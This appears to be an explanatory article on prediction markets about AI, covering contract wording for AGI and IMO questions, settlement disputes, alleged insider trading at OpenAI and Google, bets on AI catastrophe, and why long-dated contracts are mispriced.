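The table applies the decisive words of four AI questions to invented cases. The last two questions come from Manifold.

| Question | Decisive words | Invented case | Argument for "Yes" | Argument for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will any company achieve AGI? | "explicitly state" | A company writes that its model "meets our definition of AGI" | It has claimed AGI by name | It has claimed only to meet its own definition |
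| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | "announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029" | In February 2030, OpenAI announces that it attained AGI in 2029 | It attained AGI before the deadline | It announced this after the deadline |
| Will an AI win a gold medal on IMO 2025? | "the same time limits as human competitors" | A laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a model at once | The copies stop when the students do | The copies use far more working time in total |
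| Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get gold? | "some people unaffiliated with the lab" | Only paid outside testers have used the model | The testers are not employees | The laboratory chose and paid them |

The OpenAI case closely resembles the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin, in which the event came before the deadline and the disclosure came after it.

### Whether an AI won a gold medal

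In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for a gold medal. The IMO's coordinators marked Google's answers, while former medalists marked OpenAI's.

A Polymarket contract on this subject drew 929 traders and $1 million in volume, according to Struct, a site that tracks the exchange. It would pay "Yes" if "any AI gets a gold medal" in the IMO by the end of 2025. The terms also named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, which are separate projects with their own rules. The contract would pay if either source showed that an AI had "won the challenge/prize". Neither laboratory had done that, though many people would have thought the July results settled the question. The IMO also awards medals only to students,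 so on a very literal reading no AI could get one.

In the last recorded trades, "No" sold for 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain that the narrower reading would prevail. Polymarket still reused the clause for 2026. In June, "Yes" on the new contract traded at 82 cents, although volume was only $6,000, according to Struct. Either these traders expected an AI to win one of the two competitions, or they were relying on the first sentence.

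Mantic had written a more careful version on Manifold, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which required a gold-medal score rather than an actual medal. It allowed proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, and the result had to appear in reliable publications within a month. Those terms fit the July results much better, but Mantic still had to decide which publications were reliable and whether the laboratories had kept to the time limit.

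### Easy questions and faithful ones

It is easy to check whether a company has announced AGI, but the company might announce it early to attract investors, or avoid the term for years so as not to alarm regulators. A benchmark score at least measures performance, but a model can pass a test without having the wider ability people care about, as the leaderboard contracts show.

One of Metaculus's best-known questions on AGI uses a fuller definition. It requires a single system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person. The system must also do well on two sets of written problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. This is much closer to what most people mean by general intelligence. But somebody has to organize the Turing test, and a system that could do everything except build the car would leave the question open. Many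 forecasters would then feel the answer was wrong, even though Metaculus had applied its criteria correctly.

Better drafting of questions may prevent fewer disputes than one would expect. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports. That goes a little too far, since the models may have been poor at spotting ambiguities. Still, Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes ended in "too early", and better wording can do little to stop people from proposing an outcome too soon.

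Wen and colleagues also tested language models as judges. The best one matched UMA's final answer in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets. UMA's voters can be wrong, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. A model would also be an awkward judge of whether its own developer, or a competitor, had achieved AGI.

When a contract depends on an AI proving a mathematical theorem, a computer can check a formal proof. Traders could then agree on whether the proof was correct but might still disagree about whether the AI had found it or had only helped the mathematicians who did.

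### Federal requirements and a losing trader's options

Federal law does not specify how an exchange must define AGI. It does require a registered exchange to follow core principles on enforcement and manipulation and to publish its terms. Under CFTC guidance, the settlement source should be reliable, public and timely. An OpenAI announcement would be public and timely, but its reliability would depend on whether the contract is about AGI or about what OpenAI says. Exchanges therefore have good reason to use "announce" in the contract's title as well as in its rules.

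The Commodity Exchange Act requires exchanges to provide alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, where appropriate. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi has no formal arbitration process or independent appeal for settlements. A losing trader can complain to Kalshi or the CFTC, or go to court. The Act lets traders recover actual losses from an exchange that fails to enforce its own rules, but only if they prove it acted in bad faith. An honest mistake about whether a preview was a "release" would probably not count as bad faith. Traders may do better to argue, as the Khamenei plaintiffs do, that the exchange misled them before they bought.

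These rules do not cover Polymarket's offshore exchange. Before UMA's voters decide a dispute, a trader there can post a bond, submit evidence or ask for a clarification. Afterwards, the trader can only sue, as in the case over Strategy's bitcoin. The plaintiffs in that case rely on contract law and New York's consumer protection law, and they want $1 for each "Yes" share plus legal costs. If they win, Polymarket could owe money to traders whom UMA's voters had ruled against, and it would have a strong reason to stop treating the vote as final.

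On Manifold and Metaculus, a user can ask the question's author or the site's staff to reconsider how a question was resolved. Correcting a mistake is fairly simple because mana and scores are entries in the site's records. By the time a Polymarket trader wins in court, the traders who were paid may have withdrawn their money.

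## Insider trading at AI companies: the OpenAI dismissal and the Google prosecution

Even when a contract is clear and settled correctly, traders can lose to someone who knew the answer in advance. Staff at AI companies often learn launch dates and test results before the public does. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million that way. The contracts in the Google case concerned search rankings, not AI, but prosecutors could use the same legal theory against an engineer who bet on a model release.

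### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to the Wired report as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or say which contracts they traded or whether they made any money.

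Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, under wallet addresses instead of names. The financial data firm Unusual Whales searched these records for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's browser, as well as Sam Altman's position as chief executive. In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

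The blockchain is good evidence of when each wallet traded and how much it bet, but not of who owns it. The 13 wallets could belong to anywhere from one to 13 people. An owner could be an OpenAI employee, a supplier, a journalist who received the announcement early, or someone who followed public rumors. OpenAI has not said whether the dismissed employee owned any of the 60 wallets.

Judging how common insider trading is also requires knowing how many new wallets bet the wrong way. Thirteen winning wallets would be unremarkable if 100 new wallets had bet on the browser's launch date, but very suspicious if only 14 had.

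One of the flagged bets has a plausible innocent explanation. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return and made more than $16,000. News outlets were already reporting talks about his return. The 13 wallets are harder to explain innocently, and an investigator would have good reason to ask who funded them.

### The Google prosecution

Google publishes a "Year in Search" list of top trending searches every December. In October 2025, Polymarket opened contracts on who would appear in that year's list and who would come first. On May 27, 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland.

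The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that Spagnuolo looked up confidential data in an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner and traded under the name "AlphaRaccoon". Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, the account risked $2,754,092 on markets related to that data and profited by about $1.2 million.

The order of the trades is important evidence. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, Spagnuolo allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would top the list, then switched to the singer D4vd after Google's internal data changed. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that most traders at the time gave D4vd a "near-zero probability" of coming first.

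Most of the money probably went on bets with smaller returns. The account's results were nearly perfect, and if every contract had won, its $2.75 million stake and $1.2 million profit would imply an average price of about 70 cents. Someone who knows the list can also bet against everyone who is not on it, and these "No" contracts are often expensive because most people already expect them to win.

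Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes allegations that the account then transferred about 5 million digital dollars to another wallet and that some later transactions went through a service that advertises privacy protection. The username also allegedly disappeared from the account after people online began to suspect that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google.

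Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The CFTC sued him the same day, seeking repayment, penalties and a trading ban. Google placed him on leave, and a judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*.

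### How the law reaches an employee's bet

The commodities fraud charge relies on Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act. The section prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a futures contract or a sale of a commodity (DLA Piper, 2026). The CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011 to implement the ban. The rule does not specifically ban insider trading, so prosecutors rely on the misappropriation theory, under which an employee who promises to keep information confidential and then secretly trades on it deceives the employer.

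If a laboratory employee bought the 35-cent contract on a model release, the government would have to prove four things:

- The contract was a swap or another product that the rule covers.
- The information was not public and was important enough to matter to traders.
- The employee owed the laboratory a duty of confidentiality.
- The employee intentionally or recklessly breached that duty by trading on the information.

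An employee can break this rule without telling anyone the launch date. This issue arose in the prosecution of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier who helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors accuse him of turning $33,934 into more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on Maduro's removal and US action in Venezuela. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that he never disclosed the operation, but Judge Margaret Garnett ruled that they could not present his compliance with nondisclosure agreements as a defense to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

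Securities law also uses the misappropriation theory, but it separately requires company insiders either to disclose important information before trading the company's shares or not to trade. They owe this duty to shareholders, who are on the other side of the trade. Derivatives law has no such general duty because businesses use derivatives to protect themselves against risks they know about. For example, an oil company that plans to close a refinery can trade oil futures before it announces the closure.

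By the same logic, a laboratory that traded on its own launch date would not misappropriate anything, because the information belongs to the laboratory. It could still break the ban on manipulation or the exchange's rules. The rule also allows outsiders to trade on good research, because they have not deceived anyone.

In 2010, Congress passed an additional ban for government employees. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the star of a film about traders who try to get a crop report early. According to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026), the CFTC used it for the first time against Van Dyke. It could also apply to an official who bet on tighter export limits for AI chips before the government announced them.

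Wire fraud does not require a swap, but it does require a scheme to obtain money or property. In July 2025, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at the digital collectibles marketplace OpenSea. He had bought collectibles before OpenSea featured them on its homepage. As Sidley explains, the court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. That value would probably be easier to show for a flagship model's launch date than for OpenSea's homepage choices, since a competitor could plan its own launch around the date.

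### Spagnuolo's motion to dismiss

On September 2, 2026, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes Wired's report that the motion did not outright deny that he had made money from internal information. No ruling had been reported by early December.

His lawyers argued that the contracts were bets, not swaps, much as the states argue about Kalshi's sports contracts. Sidley thinks prosecutors may have a harder time in this case than in Van Dyke's, because Maduro's removal could affect oil prices, while the search list seems mainly to affect Google's own revenue. A contract on a flagship AI model should be easier to defend as a swap, though it might be a security-based swap.

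The Van Dyke case will test the swap argument first. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors said the contracts "are inherently economic" and would qualify as swaps even under the narrow readings of two appeals courts. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Garnett asked the defense to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She later denied Van Dyke's motion to dismiss but left the swap question for trial, and jury selection began on December 7. The answer could decide three of the five charges against him. It would not bind the court in Spagnuolo's case, but an acquittal on those charges would give prosecutors a reason to be more careful.

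Spagnuolo also argued that US law did not apply to him because he is an Italian citizen who traded from Zurich on an exchange closed to Americans. Polymarket is headquartered in New York, but a company ostensibly based in Panama runs the exchange. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* explains that the Act applies to foreign activities with a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce or effect on it. Prosecutors can point out that the data belonged to a Californian company, but Debevoise notes that the complaint contains few facts connecting Spagnuolo's conduct with the United States. If he wins on this point, AI companies' overseas staff could trade on Polymarket's offshore exchange with less fear of US commodities law.

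His last argument was that the search data had no commercial value to Google. The complaint had already alleged that early disclosure would reduce advertising revenue and waste a coordinated launch. A Google spokesperson's statement that the tool was "available to all employees" may help the defense, because it makes the data look less closely guarded. But the spokesperson also called the data confidential and said that using it to place bets was a serious breach of company policy.

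The three charges do not depend on the same facts. The wire fraud charge could survive even if the contracts were not swaps. If that charge failed because the data was not property, the money laundering charge would probably fail too, since it concerns the proceeds of the alleged wire fraud.

### How exchanges and AI companies try to stop insiders

Until recently, traders mostly risked discipline by the exchange, which can take back profits and close accounts but cannot send anyone to prison. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that in February 2026 Kalshi banned a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California. The editor had to pay about $20,000 and was suspended for two years. The candidate, who had bet on his own campaign, had to pay about $2,250 and was suspended for five years.

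The CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory about the two cases that month. It explained that trading on a prediction market with misappropriated information could violate existing prohibitions in Section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1, as it could on any other derivatives market. It added that the agency could pursue illegal trading on any registered exchange, and reminded exchanges of their duty to monitor trading and enforce their own rules. In April, the CFTC sued Van Dyke in its first insider trading case over event contracts.

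Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff search social media and employment records for connections between traders and events. For elections, they compare customers' names with federal lists of paid campaign staff. Kalshi says its checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading.

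There is no comparable public list of people who work at AI laboratories, let alone of those who know a launch date. Contractors, early customers and employees' partners may also know the date. According to Sidley, one leading platform said in late May that it would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading. This would help most if the platform applied it to contracts on model releases and rankings, though it would still miss a friend who traded on an employee's behalf.

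The reporting rule that the CFTC approved in November 2026 also requires exchanges to collect traders' identities. Investigators can then compare the people who bought shortly before a launch with the laboratory's records of who knew about it. They can't make this comparison when an exchange records only addresses, as with the wallets that Unusual Whales flagged. But the rule covers only exchanges that the CFTC regulates, so a trader can avoid it by using an offshore platform.

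Polymarket says that it prohibits insider trading and that it flagged both Van Dyke and Spagnuolo to the authorities. A public blockchain can help investigators even if it doesn't name traders, because anyone can search it for suspicious patterns. Amateurs were speculating online about Spagnuolo's account long before prosecutors announced the charges.

AI companies can also punish trades that the law does not reach. OpenAI told Wired that its policies forbid employees from using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Under this wording, employees may still bet on OpenAI's products using public information, so the ban is hard to enforce because the company has to show what the employee knew. A ban on all contracts about the company, its products and its competitors would be easier to apply. Debevoise advises companies to define confidential information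 broadly enough to include product launches and platform rankings, and to keep records of who looks at sensitive data. The Google case would have been much harder to build without such records.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, once described insiders' incentive to reveal what they know as an advantage. According to Gizmodo, he told Axios that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". The legal scholar Henry Manne made a similar argument about shares in 1966. If a prediction market is meant to produce accurate probabilities, it seems odd to exclude the people who know most.

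The benefit depends on what insiders know and how early they trade. If insiders did own the 13 wallets, they gave the public at most 40 hours' notice of a browser, which is not very useful. A contract on whether a laboratory's next model will fail a safety test could be much more useful, because an employee might know of a serious problem that the company wants to hide. But a rising price would not explain the problem or provide evidence of it, as a report to a regulator or journalist could. The employee would also have a financial reason to keep quiet until they had finished buying.

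Employers object that staff have no right to trade on information that belongs to the company. This objection is strong for launch dates and search rankings, but weaker if a company is concealing a danger. Even market operators who care only about accuracy have a further reason to exclude insiders, because insiders' profits come from the people whose trading keeps the market running.

Suppose that, based on public information, the chance of a March release is 35%, and that one trader in ten is an insider who knows whether it will happen. Insiders buy "Yes" if the release is coming and sell it otherwise. Everyone else is equally likely to buy or sell, and a market maker cannot tell the two groups apart.

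Across 2,000 such markets, with one trader arriving in each, the release would happen in 700, where 70 insiders and 315 other traders would buy. In the other 1,300, no insiders would buy, but 585 other traders would. The market maker would therefore receive 970 buy orders, 385 of them (39.7%) in markets where the release happens. Selling "Yes" at 35 cents would lose an average of 4.7 cents per contract, so the market maker would have to charge 39.7 cents to break even. The same calculation for the 1,030 sell orders gives a break-even price of 30.6 cents.

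| Share of traders who are insiders | Market maker buys "Yes" at | Market maker sells "Yes" at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 cents | 35.0 cents | 0 |
| 10% | 30.6 cents | 39.7 cents | 9.1 cents |
| 30% | 22.5 cents | 50.0 cents | 27.5 cents |
| 50% | 15.2 cents | 61.8 cents | 46.6 cents |

An outsider whose research suggests a 45% chance would buy at 39.7 cents but not at 50 cents. As the gap grows, more outsiders leave, so insiders make up a larger share of the remaining traders and the market maker has to widen the gap again. In a thinly traded AI market, the market maker may withdraw.

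The calculation also partly supports Coplan's argument. When 30% of traders are insiders, a single purchase justifies raising the estimate from 35% to 50%, because the buyer is much more likely to be an insider. Insiders can therefore make the price more accurate shortly before a launch while driving away the outsiders who might have produced a useful estimate months earlier. The earlier estimate is usually more valuable for forecasting AI progress.

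Accurate prices can also reveal information that should stay secret for a while. Suppose a laboratory delays a release because its testers have found a way to make the model help with cyberattacks, and the same weakness exists in a model already on sale. If employees buy "No" contracts on the release, a sudden fall in the price of "Yes" could prompt attackers to look for a problem before the laboratory has fixed it. Combined with rumors, the price might help them work out which model to examine, though it would not identify the weakness.

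Employees who can change the launch date create a different problem. A manager who holds 10,000 "No" contracts bought at 65 cents gains $3,500 if the release slips from March 31 to April 1. A manager who holds "Yes" contracts gains if the deadline is met, and might cut a safety test short to meet it. Senior staff at AI laboratories may not risk their jobs for $3,500, but the alleged profit in the Google case was more than 300 times larger. An exchange that welcomed informed traders would still need to exclude anyone who can influence the date.

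## Contracts on AI catastrophe and distant milestones

No rule can make winnings from a bet on human extinction useful, because nobody would be left to spend them. People who want to make such a bet have had to do so privately, with the person who expects to survive paying first. Less extreme contracts on AI risk can pay out normally, but many take years to settle, and their prices can stay wrong for most of that time.

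### A bet on the end of the world

In early 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then.

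An ordinary bet would have paid Yudkowsky only when the money was useless to him. Caplan instead paid at the start, which gave Yudkowsky 13 years to use the $100.

The terms imply a break-even probability. If Caplan had invested the $100 at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of *r* for *T* years, he would have 100(1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money. By betting, he expects to receive 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that AI ends the world first. The two are equal when:

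100(1 + r)^T = 200(1 − p)

With *r* at 2% and *T* at 13 years, the left side is $129.40, so 1 − *p* is 0.647 and *p* is about 35%. Caplan gains on average if the true chance is lower. If he thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay, his break-even point would fall to 28%.

Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years, so 35% should not be read as the pair's joint estimate, the way a market price is. Interest rates matter for Yudkowsky's side too. If he could borrow $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and the end of the world would cancel either debt. The loan would be better for him whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or 99%. As long as lenders ignore the risk of extinction, their rates limit what a pessimist should agree to repay, so the terms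 of such a bet are weak evidence of how pessimistic that person is.

People who take the pessimistic side therefore tend to have other reasons. In 2024, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI at the request of Greg Colbourn, who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Colbourn must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. In the comments on Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, several people told Colbourn to take out a loan instead. He replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger.

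In 2026, Colbourn also accepted $250 from Caplan and promised to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) points out that he will now double his money in under four years. At a 2% real rate, his break-even chance of doom is about 46%. That is roughly 14% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period, compared with 3.3% a year in the Yudkowsky bet.

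These deals depend on trust. Colbourn considered offering his house as security but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Grilo calculated that he needed at least 60% of the promised money to beat a stock market fund, and he expected to receive 90%.

An exchange cannot easily offer the same deal, because it locks up traders' stakes so that they don't have to trust each other. If Yudkowsky had needed to lock up $200 to receive Caplan's $100, he would have had $100 less to spend until 2030, and he might expect to be dead by then. Someone who bought an ordinary "Yes" contract on extinction could hope to resell it at a higher price as fear spread, but each later buyer would face the same problem.

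The payout problem is milder for events that people survive. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, his side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. But it would win only in a much richer country, where an extra dollar would probably matter less. If people who are 15% richer value a dollar 13% less, the break-even chance rises to about 22%.

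### Why a five-year contract can be badly priced

Suppose an exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if an AI accident kills more than 1,000 people within five years, and every trader puts the chance at 2%. Traders who could earn 4% a year elsewhere want the same return here. If the exchange pays no interest, that return has to come entirely from the contract's price, so the contract may not trade at 2 cents even though everyone agrees on the probability.

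Over five years, $1 invested at 4% a year grows to 1.04⁵ = $1.217. A "Yes" contract pays 2 cents on average, so a buyer should pay at most 2 / 1.217 = 1.6 cents. A "No" contract pays 98 cents on average, so a buyer should pay at most 98 / 1.217 = 80.5 cents, which is its price when "Yes" costs 19.5 cents. If "Yes" costs between 1.6 and 19.5 cents, buying either side and holding it for the five years earns less than 4% a year on average.

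Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, call this range the "no-trade region". In this example, it is about 18 cents wide whatever the probability of the event. For an AI milestone with a 44% chance, the price could lie between 36 and 54 cents, which still gives a rough idea of the odds. For the accident, the highest possible price is almost 12 times the lowest. At a price of 10 cents, nobody whose estimate is between zero and 12% has a reason to trade.

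A trader does not have to wait five years if other traders push the price back to 2 cents next month, but those traders must also decide whether the trade is worth a possible five-year wait.

Interest on locked money narrows the range. If the exchange pays 3.5% a year, a trader who wants 4% needs only about another 0.5% a year from the price:

| Interest paid on the position | Lowest price of "Yes" | Highest price of "Yes" |
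|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 cents | 19.5 cents |
| 2% a year | 1.8 cents | 11.2 cents |
| 3.5% a year | 2.0 cents | 4.4 cents |
| 4% a year | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |

In early December 2026, Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to customers with an average balance of at least $250. Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so a trader cannot rely on that rate for five years. Polymarket offers 4% on selected long-running markets, but its published list covers elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine and includes no AI contracts.

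Traders may also want a return much higher than 4% a year. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, Neyman noticed that as late as June 2024, Polymarket priced a Democratic win in Kentucky at 6.5%, when he thought the real chance was about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year, apparently to keep cash for other bets. If traders wanted even 10% a year, the accident contract could trade as high as 39 cents.

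Real prices show some of the expected distortion. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade and found that contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, while those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The bias was larger when the deadline was more than 100 days away. Prices on long-dated contracts tend towards 50% because the more expensive side of a contract ties up more money. On a catastrophe contract that side is "No", so the price is likely to overstate the risk.

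More recent evidence comes from Polymarket. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) describe a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which "No" traded at around 96 cents for months. They used near-certain contracts like this one to estimate how much traders discount a delayed payment. Such contracts tended to look more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this tendency. Prices on Kalshi, which pays interest, were closer to $1, although the two exchanges differ in other ways too.

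The size of the problem is still disputed. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language models as traders. Moving the deadline from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Language models may trade more rationally than people, so these results are better evidence that interest helps than that the bias is small.

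Distant events would still be hard to predict even if traders earned full interest on their stakes. When Gebele and Matthes corrected the prices of contracts more than 180 days from settlement, the average squared error fell only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that on Manifold, where traders lock up play money, a new market with a deadline a year away gave almost no information beyond how often such questions resolve "Yes".

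### Could a payout encourage a catastrophe?

A contract that pays out after a disaster gives its holder a reason to cause one, a problem economists call moral hazard. It is most obvious with contracts on attacks, which the CFTC can already keep off registered exchanges, but it applies to contracts on accidents too. An engineer who held "Yes" contracts on a serious AI accident would profit by ignoring a fault that led to one.

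Defenders of these markets reply that the stakes are too small to matter. To gain $1 million from contracts priced at 5 cents, an attacker would have to buy about 1.05 million of them for $53,000, and traders on the other side would have to put up $1 million. That is far more than Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement by OpenAI had attracted by June 2026. Someone planning an attack could probably make more by betting against the target company's shares. An exchange could also set low betting limits, as the Policy Analysis Market planned to do.

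The other reply is that if someone who knows about a plot or a fault buys "Yes", the price rises, which gives others a warning they can investigate. "No" holders also gain from preventing the disaster. A commenter on Grilo's bet similarly said that people who bet on survival have more reason to want AI slowed down.

These replies work against each other. A market with little money in it gives attackers little to gain, but its price is a poor warning. In the five-year example, the price could rise from 2 to 10 cents without any new information. A market large enough to give a reliable warning would also pay an attacker well. The two sides' incentives are also unequal, since one careless or malicious person can cause an accident, while preventing it may take the cooperation of a whole company.

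Page and Clemen also mention a problem from earlier research, that a market can make an event more likely by giving people a reason to bring it about. The market price can still accurately reflect that higher probability.

A low limit on each trader's position is probably the best compromise for accident contracts. It would not stop a group from trading through several people, and it would reduce the reward for serious research, as such limits do on university markets.

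### Smaller incidents and new laws

An exchange can avoid much of this by asking about smaller, nearer events that are easier to check. It could ask whether an AI failure will shut down a hospital's computers this year, or whether, by the end of 2027, Congress will require a license to train very large models. Traders would be alive to collect any winnings, and their money would be tied up for months instead of years.

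It is difficult to infer the risk of a catastrophe from these prices. Suppose a market price implies a 30% chance of a serious incident this year, and an analyst believes that the risk of a later catastrophe is 4% if the incident happens and 1% if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%. If the market price doubles to 60%, the estimate rises only to 2.8%. The estimate depends mostly on the analyst's 4% and 1%, which no market has tested.

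Those figures could even be reversed, because a frightening but limited accident might lead governments and companies to take precautions that make a catastrophe less likely. Incidents can also become more common simply because more people use AI. Contracts on smaller events are still useful to anyone who cares about those events directly, such as a hospital or its insurer.

### Conditional contracts

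A conditional contract pays out in the usual way if a stated condition is met. Otherwise, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. An exchange could offer two contracts on whether a major AI accident will happen, one conditional on Congress passing a licensing law and the other on Congress not passing it. The difference between the two prices would seem to show whether the law makes such an accident less likely.

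*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health program that governments adopt only when death rates are already high. A market could correctly predict more deaths with the program than without it, even if the program saves lives.

The same could happen with AI. In this invented example, there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be hard to control, and Congress is much more likely to pass the law if it does. The law halves the risk of an accident in either case:

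| | AI is hard to control (20%) | AI is easy to control (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of an accident without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of an accident with the law | 5% | 0.5% |

The law passes in 32% of cases, and AI is hard to control in half of those. The contract on an accident if the law passes should therefore trade at about 2.8 cents, halfway between 5 and 0.5. When the law doesn't pass, AI is hard to control in only about 6% of cases, so the contract should trade at about 1.5 cents. A politician who trusted these prices would reject the law, even though it halves the risk.

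Deciding at random whether to pass the law would solve this, because the law would then be equally likely in both situations. Congress will not do that, but a laboratory could randomly assign a safety procedure to some of its projects and let people trade on the results. Conditional contracts also worsen the shortage of long-term traders, because they tie up money in trades that the exchange may cancel.

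### Interest rates as a signal

Government bonds already attract far more money than any prediction market. In an online post and later in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices should reveal what investors expect from AI.

Their argument starts from how people save. Those who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do those who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

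r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is expected growth in consumption. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, one more percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. A 3.3% yearly risk of extinction, as in the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, adds 3.3 points.

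Chow and his co-authors observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. A bond trader who thinks markets are wrong can profit before any catastrophe, because bond prices fall as soon as enough other investors become worried. This partly solves the payout problem, but the trader still earns nothing if other investors don't become worried in time.

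But the formula depends on people acting on their beliefs. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. If pessimists keep saving as usual, their fears will not affect interest rates.

The effect of growth on interest rates is also uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI leads to medical treatments that no one can buy today, people might save more to afford them later.

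Two models by the same economist predict opposite changes in interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labor that replaces human workers, and finds that interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero.

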